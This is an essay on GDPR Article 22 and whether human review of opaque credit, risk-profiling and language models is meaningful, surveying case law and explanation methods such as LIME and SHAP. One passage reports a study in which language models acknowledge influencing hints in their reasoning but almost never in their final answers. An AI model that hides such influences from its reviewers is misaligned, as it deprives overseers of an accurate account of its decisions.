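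This reasoning does not depend on whether the employee understands the score. Commercial secrecy made the score in the case opaque to the bank and to OQ, but a published table of points would meet the same three conditions if banks followed it as closely. Opacity makes close reliance more likely, because a lender that cannot see the reasons for a score cannot correct it for a factor it knows to be wrong. It can only follow the score or assess the applicant afresh. Under SCHUFA, however, a court must establish as a matter of fact which of these the lender does.

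The ruling applies less clearly to a lender that runs its own model. The CJEU tied its circumvention argument to cases involving "three stakeholders", where the party dealing with the applicant lacks the information. A lender with its own model has whatever information exists. A court could still treat the model's output as the decision, but it could not rely on the same gap in protection.

### Applying SCHUFA to government risk profiles

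The Dutch government soon had to work out what the ruling meant for its own systems. Its tax authority uses risk profiles to choose which returns officials should check more closely. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, describes how two sets of advisers came to opposite conclusions.

The Dutch state's lawyers advised in March 2024 that selecting someone for an extra check based on a profile is probably a solely automated decision that significantly affects the person. This alarmed the cabinet because no sector had a specific law allowing such decisions, so all risk profiling by public bodies might have been unlawful.

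In October 2024 the AP advised that public bodies could use risk profiling without a specific law if they met five conditions. They must look for and address the risk of discrimination in advance, check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway, and make the profiling sufficiently known to the people concerned. Any consequences of the profiling must follow only after meaningful human intervention, and the selection must not automatically have other significant effects. The cabinet adopted this advice, though Çapkurt finds parts of it hard to reconcile with Article 22.

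The disagreement is about which step counts as the decision. If it is the selection of a tax return, an official's later examination, however careful, comes after the decision has been made. If it is what the official does after examining the return, careful work can take the case outside Article 22. The complexity of the risk model doesn't directly affect either view.

Çapkurt adds that if an organisation does not disclose how much profiles influence its staff, the people affected and the courts will struggle to tell whether it has breached Article 22. The CJEU could apply its test because it knew that low scores nearly always led to refusals.

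Later rulings still deal mainly with credit scores. The trade publication PPC Land reports three. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority held that automated credit scoring indicators were unlawful under Article 22. In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes. PPC Land's short accounts do not mention opacity as a reason for classifying any of these systems as solely automated. In its reading, what matters is whether a consequence follows from the output, not whether the system is called artificial intelligence.

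### Stages before the reviewer

A credit score and a loan decision form a two-stage process, but many processes have more stages. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identify five complications in applying Article 22 when a decision passes through several stages, some automated and some manual. Three of them bear directly on the value of a human reviewer.

An early automated stage can decide an application before any person sees it. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications. A fraud filter discards 200, a model ranks the other 800, and the top 300 go to loan officers, who interview each applicant and decide. The lender can truthfully say that a person approved every loan, but it rejected 700 applicants without anyone reading their applications.

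A process can also be automated for only some people. A lender might automatically refuse the lowest-scoring applicants and have its staff carefully examine the rest. Human input would look adequate across the whole process, but the lowest-scoring applicants would get none, and, as with spot checks, the review that others received would not help them.

It is still difficult to say which step counts as the decision. It could be the filter's rejection, the ranking or the loan officer's approval, and whether the decision is classified as solely automated may depend on which step is chosen. SCHUFA settles this only for scores on which a third party draws strongly.

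Reviewers who understand the model can't help applicants whose files they never see. Even if the 300 interviewed applicants met a loan officer who could explain every step of the ranking, the other 700 would still have had no human involvement. If the lender instead sent every file to its loan officers and kept the ranking as one piece of information among several, the officers' ability to review the model's output would matter.

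Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna describe a case that the data protection authority in the German state of Saxony dealt with in 2019. The state chancellery wanted software to rank job applicants by fixed criteria, and the ranking alone would determine who got an interview. The authority considered this a solely automated decision, although people would presumably have interviewed the applicants selected by the ranking.

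### When a person has the last word

Regulators and courts used to judge whether a decision was solely automated by looking at the last stage of the process. They did so in every case that Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna studied up to April 2022. If a person with some discretion acted at that stage, the authority or court usually found that the decision was not solely automated.

The best-known example is a system that Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed to estimate job seekers' prospects. The estimates affected the support they could get. The Federal Administrative Court held that the resulting decisions were not solely automated, because a counsellor had the final say. The AMS had trained its counsellors to treat the estimate as only one source of information. In its guidelines, it also listed factors the system could not consider, such as motivation, addiction, debt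 and housing, and stated that these should be decisive.

Those grounds describe what the AMS told its counsellors to do, but do not establish how often counsellors would depart from the estimate. Polish advisers with similar authority over job seekers' categories rarely used it. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set the ruling aside in December 2023, shortly after SCHUFA. Under the SCHUFA test, guidelines and training help an employment service only to the extent that they change what counsellors do with the estimates.

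In the other cases from this period that Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna discuss, a small amount of human discretion could be enough for a decision not to count as "solely automated", and the complexity of the software mattered little.

| System | What people did | Classification | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch screening questionnaire for gun licences, scored by software | A police chief weighed the result with a background check and the applicant's own statements | Not solely automated | A bad result did not inevitably lead to refusal |
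| Customer profiles at the Spanish bank CaixaBank | Employees decided on prices and credit | Not solely automated | Employees exercised their own judgment |
| Detection of suspicious accounts on the dating app Grindr | Employees analysed each signal before removing content or blocking an account | Not solely automated | The software only produced signals |
| French university admissions, under the law before the GDPR | University staff could not influence the offers | Solely automated | Two algorithms ranked and placed the applicants |
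| Assignment of deliveries at Foodinho in Italy | Employees set the algorithm's parameters in advance | Solely automated | Setting parameters did not change the nature of the decisions |

The French algorithms were easy to understand. They ranked applicants by place of residence, order of preference and family situation, and drew lots to break ties. Their decisions were still solely automated because nobody could intervene.

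The gun-licence ruling looks weaker after SCHUFA. The police could grant a licence despite a bad result, but they refused it unless there were clear reasons to doubt the result. If applicants with bad results almost never got a licence, a court could now find that the result played a determining role, regardless of what else the police chief was entitled to consider. The CaixaBank decision has a similar weakness, because "own judgment" describes what employees were free to do, not how closely they followed the profile.

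### The rulings closest to the opacity argument

A Portuguese case from May 2021 comes closest to linking classification with a reviewer's understanding. A university planned to monitor online exams with software that would analyse students' movements and mouse and keyboard use, then score each student's likelihood of cheating. The university argued that the process was not solely automated because professors would decide whether to investigate and whether to invalidate an exam.

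The Portuguese data protection authority was not persuaded, because the professors had no guidelines for interpreting the scores and no criteria for deciding consistently. It warned that this could "lead teachers to validate the systems' decisions as a rule". Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna infer that the regulator considers a reviewer's authority and competence insufficient unless the reviewer also understands why to follow the system or depart from it.

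Even on that reading, the authority objected to a lack of guidance, and a university can provide guidance without explaining how the model combined a student's movements with their typing. The authority was also predicting how professors would behave, because the university had not yet used the software.

The other case concerned SyRI, a Dutch government system that linked data from several public bodies and produced risk reports on people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague quoted official advice on self-learning systems, in a passage that Biber reproduces. According to the advice, the human user of such a system "does not understand why the system concludes that there is a link", so a public body that bases its actions even partly on the system cannot justify them properly.

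This is very close to the argument that nobody can meaningfully review a complex model, and it appears in a judgment against the government. The court agreed that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life, but it expressly left open whether the reports were automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The government lost because the legislation revealed too little about how SyRI worked, which violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

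The advice itself concerned a public body's duty to give reasons, which can apply even when a human has clearly taken the decision.

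## What a reviewer can learn about a complex model

The lender's employee may be unable to tell why the model recommended refusal because the supplier keeps the model secret, because the employee lacks the training to read it, or because it is too complex for anyone to follow. Only complexity supports the claim that nobody can meaningfully review the output, since a supplier can disclose the model and a lender can train its staff.

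### Secrecy, training and complexity

A simple model may be able to do everything that a secret one, such as SCHUFA's, does. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested after release. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that a machine-learned model with three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. Judges cannot see how COMPAS reaches its scores, but that is not evidence that predicting arrests requires a model people cannot understand.

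Training matters because a model can be opaque to one reviewer and clear to another. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a machine-learning practitioner may be able to read a small network of linked probabilities, while a layperson may be more comfortable with a short list of weighted factors. The AP suggests that loan officers work alongside people who can evaluate the algorithm, which is a remedy for this kind of opacity.

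A model's complexity remains even after full disclosure and good training, and size alone can be enough to cause it. Ribeiro and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect anyone to understand a prediction to which hundreds of inputs contribute, even if the person can look up each input's weight.

### The model in general and the output in one case

A reviewer can know how a model works in general without knowing why it produced a particular output. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale distinguish "model-centric" explanations, which describe the whole model, from "subject-centric" explanations, which describe how it behaves around one person's case.

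A reviewer who knows how a model's error rates differ between groups can tell which of its decisions to check more closely. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model on 442,067 people's answers to an American health survey, to identify those who had already had a heart attack. At the chosen cut-off, one of the models identified 89.0% of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75.4% of the women. A nurse who knows this has a reason to question a woman more closely after the model has cleared her, even without knowing how it calculated her score. The nurse still doesn't know whether the model was wrong about this particular woman.

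Reviewers also benefit from knowing what a model leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not realise this. A judge who does know can consider the crime separately, but because the model is a black box, the judge has no good way to work out how much a serious crime should raise the score.

### From scorecards to language models

A reviewer can check the whole calculation behind a points-based scorecard. Suppose every applicant starts with 600 points, loses 40 for a missed payment and 25 for less than a year in the same job, and needs 550 for a loan. An applicant with both deductions has 535 points and is refused. If the reviewer finds that the missed payment was a bank error, the score rises to 575 and the applicant qualifies. Even if the lender fitted the points to past loans, which would make the scorecard a learned model,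 the reviewer can still add them up by hand. The scorecard doesn't show whether a new job makes this particular applicant a worse risk, but the reviewer can ask about that.

A large ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes a credit model built from 1,650 trees and a neural network, with a second small network to combine their results. Each tree is between three and eight questions deep. Tracing one refused application through all of them would take up to 10,450 yes-or-no questions, or almost three hours at one second each. A reviewer could verify every answer and still have only thousands of small adjustments, with no short reason for the refusal.

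A deep network does not even contain readable questions. Each of its units adds up weighted numbers from the previous layer and passes on a result. In the network that Pratama and Tseng used, one layer of 512 units feeds another of 256, with about 131,000 connections between those two layers alone. A reviewer could repeat the arithmetic, but the intermediate numbers have no names such as "income" or "debt". Edwards and Veale (2018) acknowledge in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that publishing the weights may not help if the weighted quantities match nothing that a person would recognise.

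A large language model is also a deep network, but it can process whole documents and produce reasons in ordinary words. If it recommends refusal and cites three missed payments in March, the employee can check the March statement to see whether they were missed, but this does not establish that they led to the recommendation.

A reviewer can check the inputs to any model if the lender shows them, though this can be slow when there are many. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of the answers needed for COMPAS, more than half of the questionnaires will contain at least one error. The reviewer can also change an input and run the model again, if the software allows it.

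### How LIME explains one output

Nobody can take in 1,650 trees at once, so developers often use a second method to produce a local explanation, which covers a single case. One of the best known is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. It measures how the model's output changes when the inputs for that case are varied, without using the model's internal workings.

For the refused applicant, LIME first generates many altered versions of the application. It runs the original model on each version and records the predicted risk. It then gives more weight to the versions that most resemble the real application, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

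$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $\pi_x$ measures how close each altered version is to the real case $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much $f$ and $g$ differ near $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for making $g$ complicated.

With this method, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered versions of the case. But if the original model's output changes abruptly close to the applicant's case, there may be no simple weighted sum that describes it faithfully. The software can measure how well the sum fits and show the result to the reviewer, who would then know when to distrust the explanation.

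### Shapley values and a misleading correction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposes an alternative called SHAP. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs and the payoff is its prediction.

The calculation starts from a base value, which is what the model would predict on average if it knew nothing about the applicant. It then adds the applicant's inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. The change can depend on which inputs came earlier, so the method averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. For input $i$, the Shapley value is

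$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the full set of inputs, $S$ is a set of inputs already added, and $f(S)$ is the prediction when only those inputs are known. The bracket is the change in the prediction when input $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

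In an invented example, factor A is a missed payment and factor B is a high level of debt. The model predicts a default risk of 0.10 with neither factor, 0.20 with either alone and 0.60 with both. The refused applicant has both.

| Order of adding the factors | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 |
| B, then A | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
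| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The values add up (0.10 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.60). Suppose the employee discovers that the missed payment was a bank error. The model's prediction with B alone is 0.20, but the employee could easily subtract A's 0.25 from 0.60 and conclude that the corrected risk is 0.35. If the lender refuses everyone above 0.30, the employee would then uphold the refusal even though the model's corrected prediction is below the cutoff.

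The software calculated both values of 0.25 correctly, but they divide up the prediction and don't show what the model would predict without one of the factors. A different model could predict 0.10 with neither factor, 0.35 with either one alone and 0.60 with both. Its Shapley values would also be 0.25 each, but for this model subtracting 0.25 would give the right answer. The explanation looks the same for both models, so the employee can't tell from it which one the lender is using.

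Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP, whose contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the base value, and which treat each input separately when the inputs do not interact. For reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, a reviewer cannot count on these contributions to predict how the output would respond to a change in an input any better than random guessing. Increasing an input with a positive contribution may not increase the output, and an input with a zero contribution may still affect it.

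The theorem concerns what a method can guarantee for every model in a broad class, so it does not show that a particular lender's explanations are useless. Such explanations work well for a linear model, for instance. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets.

They recommend asking a precise question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. To find out what the result would be without the missed payment, the employee can delete it and rerun the model, which gives 0.20. The employee doesn't need to understand the model's internal workings, but does need to be careful with inputs that depend on each other. The data that Pratama and Tseng used include both the applicant's income and the loan as a share of income, so an employee who corrects only the income would be testing an applicant who could not exist.

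### How faithful current explanations are

An explanation can be convincing and still misdescribe the model. Researchers therefore distinguish plausibility, how reasonable an explanation seems to a reader, from faithfulness, how well it reflects what the model did. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes a common test of faithfulness that hides the inputs an explanation ranks as important and measures how much the prediction changes. If the prediction barely changes, the explanation has probably picked the wrong inputs.

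Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box can never be completely faithful, because it would then be identical to the model and make the model unnecessary. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, a reviewer can't know whether a given case is in the other 10%. The argument is sound for an explanation of the whole model. LIME is meant only to describe the model's behaviour near one case, and testing can show how well it does so.

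Recent tests of explanation methods give mixed results. Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied several methods to a model whose true overall ranking of inputs by importance they could determine exactly. They scored each method's ranking against the true one, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relationship. A version of SHAP scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME scored about 0.63 however many samples it used, and its top ten inputs included only about six of the true ten. These results concern importance across the whole population, so they do not directly measure how accurate an explanation a doctor would receive for one patient.

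*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested explanations of individual predictions and found that their reliability depended heavily on the data. On Californian house prices, SHAP and LIME each failed a faithfulness test 6% of the time. On wine quality ratings, SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. A lender therefore can't rely on a published failure rate and would have to test explanations on its own model.

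*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found that explanations tended to be less faithful in cases the models got wrong, especially with LIME. This is more worrying for human review, because those are the cases in which the reviewer most needs to see what the model did.

Two explanation methods can also give different results for the same model. Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME had eight of their top ten inputs in common but ranked them quite differently. LIME's top input, whether the applicant owns a home, was eleventh under SHAP. An employee who sees both lists learns roughly which inputs matter, but not which one matters most.

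Even a faithful explanation can leave out something that affected the outcome. The ensemble that Pratama and Tseng built relied heavily on an internal loan grade, which reflected past defaults. Explanations therefore gave the separate record of past defaults almost no importance. A loan officer reading one could wrongly conclude that the applicant's old default had played no part, and so not check whether the record of it was correct.

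Retraining can also change the explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models of nearly identical accuracy gave opposite explanations, with the same input raising the prediction in one and lowering it in another. The reasons reviewers have learned to expect may therefore no longer apply after an update, even if accuracy has hardly changed. This does not make an explanation of the lender's current model false.

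### Reasons in a language model's own words

A table of contributions is hard to read, so some developers have a language model turn it into prose. Pratama and Tseng tried this with a small language model that has 2.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). In the one case they audited, an applicant with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow the same amount, and the credit model predicted a 94% risk of default.

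The resulting paragraph was fluent, but it said that the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a new venture had raised the risk. According to the contributions supplied to the language model, all three had lowered it. The paragraph also omitted the size of the loan, by far the largest factor. This is a single failure of a small model, so it gives no error rate, and a larger model might do better, but it shows that supplying the right numbers is not enough to ensure an accurate explanation. Pratama and Tseng recommend that software check every stated factor and its direction against the numbers before anyone reads the text.

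When the language model itself makes the recommendation, the reviewer has no such table to compare with its reasons. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) examined whether this reasoning and the final answers acknowledged hints that could influence the result. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 93.0% of cases and in its answer in none. For two other models, the rates were about 98% in the reasoning and 3% to 5% in the answers. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword searches, but the gap is very large. A loan officer who reads only the final answer from such a model would almost never learn of the hint.

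Reading the full reasoning is better but doesn't completely solve the problem. Overall faithfulness in the same study was 69.7% by one automated grading method and 82.6% by another, so the measurement itself is uncertain. Faithfulness was also lower when the hint involved social pressure than when it involved breaking a rule. The written reasoning could therefore omit the influence of a note in the file that the branch manager expects a refusal.

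To avoid relying on the model's own account, some researchers are trying to build tools that translate its internal activity into text. The translation can be plausible and still misdescribe that activity. A lender would need to know how the developers tested the tool, for example by altering the activity and checking that the model's recommendation changed as the translation implied.

### Confidence scores and calibration

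A reviewer who can't learn why a model gave an output may still learn how often such outputs are right. Many models produce a confidence score, such as a 0.60 probability of default. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the predicted outcome occurs, so that about 60 of every 100 applicants with a score of 0.60 default.

Models can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. In the heart-attack study, several models' risk estimates were too high or too low by an average of 23 to 29 percentage points, because the developers had given the rare positive cases extra weight in training. A standard correction reduced the error to half a point or less without making the ranking worse. Pratama and Tseng did not apply such a correction, and their credit model was off by about 12 points on average. An employee can't detect such errors by looking at a score, so the lender has to test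 for them.

A reviewer can learn little about a single applicant from a score, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. If 100 people have a score of 0.60, then 40 of them will repay, but the reviewer can't tell from the score which 40. A model that gave every applicant the overall default rate would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the lender choose between them.

A method can also work well on average but poorly for particular groups. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested a technique called conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. When the set contains both "yes" and "no", a human should review the case. The set contained the right answer for 90% of people overall but only 82% of those aged 60 or over. The method referred 59% of this older group to a human, and its single answers for the rest were wrong 44% of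 the time. Applying the 90% target to each group separately raised the older group's figure to 90%, but 71% of them then needed human review.

A score may also be less stable than it looks. When Pratama and Tseng changed the inputs to their credit model by about 1%, the predicted risk moved by almost 8 percentage points on average, and by 33 points in the most extreme case. An applicant who rounds their income could therefore cross the cut-off. A reviewer could detect this instability by rerunning the model with slightly different figures, but not from the confidence score.

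### Models that people can read

Rudin's answer to these difficulties is to use models that people can read instead of trying to explain black boxes. Such a model might be a short list of rules, a small decision tree, a scorecard or an additive model. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs. The explanation of a readable model is exact because the model itself is the explanation.

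In the two-factor example, an additive model with a term for the pair could show a starting risk of 0.10, plus 0.10 for the missed payment, 0.10 for the debt and 0.30 for having both. An employee who removes the missed payment would see that its 0.10 and the pair's 0.30 both disappear, and would correctly conclude that the risk falls to 0.20.

The dispute is about how much accuracy is lost by using a simpler model. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth for data with meaningful columns, such as income and payment history. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) explains that many outcomes are noisy. Two people with identical records may behave differently, and no model can predict the difference. When outcomes are noisy, many models can be about equally accurate, and some of these are likely to be simple. Rudin recalls that a researcher at the credit-scoring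 company Fair Isaac found that an elaborate scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connections on the same data.

The heart-attack study supports this view. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random person who has had a heart attack above a random person who has not. After they removed two inputs that gave away the diagnosis, the additive model scored 0.843 and the best of its nine competitors scored 0.844. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) also cites an earlier comparison as strong evidence against the trade-off, but notes that that comparison omitted several kinds of interpretable model.

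Other results favour complex models. On the same measure, Pratama and Tseng's credit ensemble scored 0.954, while a simple logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, scored 0.866. At the chosen cut-offs, the ensemble wrongly rejected 40 of 5,095 good borrowers and the logistic regression rejected 570. But Rudin considers purely linear models too simple for most problems, and Pratama and Tseng did not test an additive model with curves, so the comparison does not show how much worse a stronger readable model would have done than the ensemble.

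Newer models for tabular data have also raised the standard. *TabAbax* (2026) compared 99 methods on 51 datasets, and a model called Kumo-Tabular had a win rate of 95%, compared with 56% for a carefully tuned ensemble of trees. It is also far ahead of the older generation of models that the heart-attack study included. Win rates measure how often a model does better, not by how much, and a small gain may not justify a model that reviewers cannot follow. Still, a lender can no longer assume that a readable model will match the best available one, and should compare the two on its own loans.

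Rudin has proposed that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), organisations would probably rarely, if ever, use black boxes for these decisions under such a rule. Article 22 contains no such requirement. But where an interpretable model would work equally well, a lender whose staff cannot follow its model chose that model and could replace it with one they can follow.

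Using an interpretable model instead is a much weaker option for images and language. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate there, because the data usually contain the right answer and a more powerful model can find it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes efforts to train language models that are interpretable from the start. A lender that uses an ordinary language model to read bank statements has no scorecard to replace it with, so its employees have to check the model's recommendation against the statements.

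## The argument that review of opaque models cannot be meaningful

The lender's employee can check the inputs, rerun the model with a corrected figure and find out how often its scores are wrong, and may still be unable to say why it recommended refusing this applicant. Some people think this gap settles the legal question, though few of them spell out the reasoning. In full, it runs as follows:

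1. A person is meaningfully involved in a decision only if they assess the model's recommendation on its merits.
2. Nobody can assess a recommendation on its merits without knowing why the model made it.
3. Nobody can know why a complex learned model made a particular recommendation.
4. Review of such a model is therefore always a token review, and the decision remains solely automated.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false. Weakening a premise also weakens the conclusion. For example, if people can sometimes find out why a complex model made a recommendation, human review of its recommendations need not always be token.

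### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

In the strong version of the argument, review of a complex learned model can never be meaningful, whatever the organisation does. In the conditional version, review is meaningful only if the organisation adds measures such as explanations and training. In the weakest version, opacity is one factor among several, and a good process can outweigh it. If the strong version is right, the lender cannot avoid Article 22 by employing reviewers. If the weakest is right, the lender can keep its model and give the reviewers more time and documents.

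The strong version of this argument appeared in responses to the Dutch regulator's 2025 consultation. Some respondents said that meaningful intervention is impossible where nobody can explain the data and algorithms in a way people understand, and gave the example of machine-learning systems that look for complex patterns in data. Respondents also wanted the guidance to mention techniques for explaining outputs. The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, summarised the responses without attributing them individually. They came from public bodies, foundations, companies, trade associations and academics, among others. The summary does not give the number of respondents who took the strong view or their reasoning, so it shows that the view has supporters but adds little to the case for it.

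This argument does not seem to have persuaded the regulator. Its draft had already allowed that review of learned models could be meaningful, and Digital Policy Alert's summary of the final guidance lists requirements for interfaces, workloads, training and monitoring, but no exclusion for models that nobody can explain.

Regulators mostly hold something like the conditional version. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The system must let operators intervene, and operators must have enough information to understand and evaluate its decisions, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. An organisation can arrange all of this in principle. The ICO warns in older guidance that a system too complex to explain "may also be too complex to meaningfully contest, intervene on, review". This warning concerns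 the safeguards after a solely automated decision, but the ICO says that similar conditions make human involvement meaningful before a decision is made. It advises organisations to plan for interpretability when they design the system.

Lawyers and campaigners have put the condition more strictly. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reads the ICO's 2026 guidance as requiring a decision-maker to "understand the basis of the automated output". That requirement is closer to premise 2 than the draft's own criterion on training. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) told the Dutch regulator that reviewers need to see the reasoning behind a result as well as the result itself. It also wanted a duty to shut systems down when human control is no longer possible. Under that duty, a lender with an uncontrollable model would have to stop using it, whereas under the strong version it could keep using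 the model if it met the conditions of Article 22.

The weakest version of the argument matches the UK statute's clause on profiling and the 2019 post by Binns and Gallo, which treated lack of interpretability as a risk factor. Data Protection Report's comment on the post went further, but not as far as the strong version.

### Whether the reviewer must assess the recommendation

Premise 1 is mostly right. A reviewer who reversed every tenth refusal without opening the file would influence the outcomes without reviewing the decisions. The ICO wants reviewers to "weigh-up" and "interpret" the recommendation, and to consider the input data and other factors.

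"Meaningful" has no settled definition. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observed that European law had embraced the idea of a right to a human decision but that no jurisdiction had defined it precisely. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found that seven called for "meaningful" human input but none of the seven defined the term. Green inferred from them that meaningful input requires, among other things, that reviewers understand how the algorithm operates. This supports the opacity argument, although a reviewer can understand how an algorithm operates without knowing why it produced a particular output.

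A person can also make a real contribution without assessing the algorithm's recommendation. In an example from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a delivery service receives a customer's complaint about a courier. An algorithm uses the customer's rating to select complaints for further investigation. An employee also reads the complaint and judges whether it is specific and serious enough, since a vague one may be an attempt to harass the courier. The company decides only after both steps. The employee assesses something the algorithm does not, and can do so without evaluating the algorithm's output.

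Premise 1 is therefore more plausible if it requires the reviewer to assess the person's case, considering the recommendation along with the other material. Supporters of the opacity argument can accept this change, but it makes their next premise harder to defend.

### Whether the reviewer must know the model's reasons

Assessing a recommendation "on its merits" could mean asking whether the refusal is right for this applicant or whether the model had good grounds for it. Premise 1 is plausible if the phrase has the first meaning, but premise 2 is plausible only if it has the second. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

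Suppose the employee calls the applicant and learns that she has just moved from a temporary contract to a permanent job at a higher salary. Her payslips and a letter from her employer confirm it. The employee can reasonably conclude that the refusal is a mistake. The model may have refused her because of her employment history or something else, but the employee doesn't need to know which to see that the applicant can afford the repayments.

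The ICO's examples fit this reading. In one, a recruiter interviews the candidate in person. In another, from *Meaningful human involvement*, a recruiter reads an AI tool's scores alongside the candidates' answers, with access to their CVs, before deciding who advances. The ICO counts this second example as meaningful involvement without requiring the recruiter to know why the tool ranked one candidate above another.

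Reuben Binns, who co-wrote the 2019 post, has since given a philosophical reason for thinking this is the human's proper job. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) defends a notion of individual justice, under which a decision-maker assesses each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this kind of justice. A learned model generalises from past cases by design, so it would fall short even if everyone could understand how it worked. The employee provides that individual assessment by considering the applicant's circumstances, which doesn't require knowledge of the model's weights.

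Binns notes that individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and that applying human judgment unevenly can itself create inequities. An officer might telephone applicants who remind him of his friends and accept the score for everyone else. Respondents to the Dutch consultation described this pattern as selective automation bias. His review would then be meaningful for some applicants and token for others, even though the model was equally opaque in every case.

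The legal scholar Francesca Palmiotto reaches a similar result from the case law in *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024). According to Palmiotto, whether Article 22 applies depends on how an organisation uses a system in a particular case, not on the type of system. Authorities and courts look at whether the human reviewer considered anything besides the system's output, and at the reviewer's competence, training and authority. They also look at the organisation's reporting lines, chains of approval and internal policies. Palmiotto does not list the model's complexity as a factor.

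One of Palmiotto's examples is ETIAS, the EU's scheme for authorising travel by visitors who need no visa. The system compares each application with security databases and risk indicators. If nothing matches, it is to issue the authorisation automatically. If something does, an official in the responsible country examines the application and decides. Palmiotto treats the automatic approvals as solely automated decisions, whereas a refusal requires human intervention. A rule that classified systems by how hard they are to understand would have to treat both the same way, because both involve the same software.

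A 2018 decision by France's Conseil constitutionnel gives premise 2 some support. According to an account quoted by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the court treated human intervention as a fundamental safeguard and linked it to being able to explain to people, in detail and in an intelligible form, how an algorithm had processed their data. This link suggests that an organisation has to understand its own system before a human can control it. But the explanation is for the affected person, and the decision, as quoted, does not make each reviewer's involvement depend on having it.

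### A worked example

A reviewer may be able to correct some of a model's errors without knowing its reasons. Suppose a model recommends 100 refusals, of which 10 are wrong because the applicants would have repaid. The reviewer has no insight into the model, but she has independent evidence from payslips and telephone calls. She spots 60% of the wrong refusals, mistakenly doubts 5% of the right ones, and overrides the model whenever she has doubts.

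She corrects 6 of the 10 wrong refusals and reverses 4.5 of the 90 right ones on average. That leaves 4 wrong refusals and 4.5 wrong approvals, or 8.5 errors instead of 10. She overrides the model in 10.5% of cases.

Another reviewer has the same override rate but picks the cases at random.

| | No overrides | Overrides based on independent evidence | Random overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides per 100 refusals | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
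| Wrong refusals corrected | 0 | 6 | 1.05 |
| Right refusals reversed | 0 | 4.5 | 9.45 |
| Errors remaining | 10 | 8.5 | 18.4 |

Neither reviewer knows why the model recommended any of the refusals, yet one improves the decisions and the other nearly doubles the number of errors. The difference is due to the evidence about the applicants. This is a counterexample to premise 2, as long as such evidence exists and the reviewer has time to use it.

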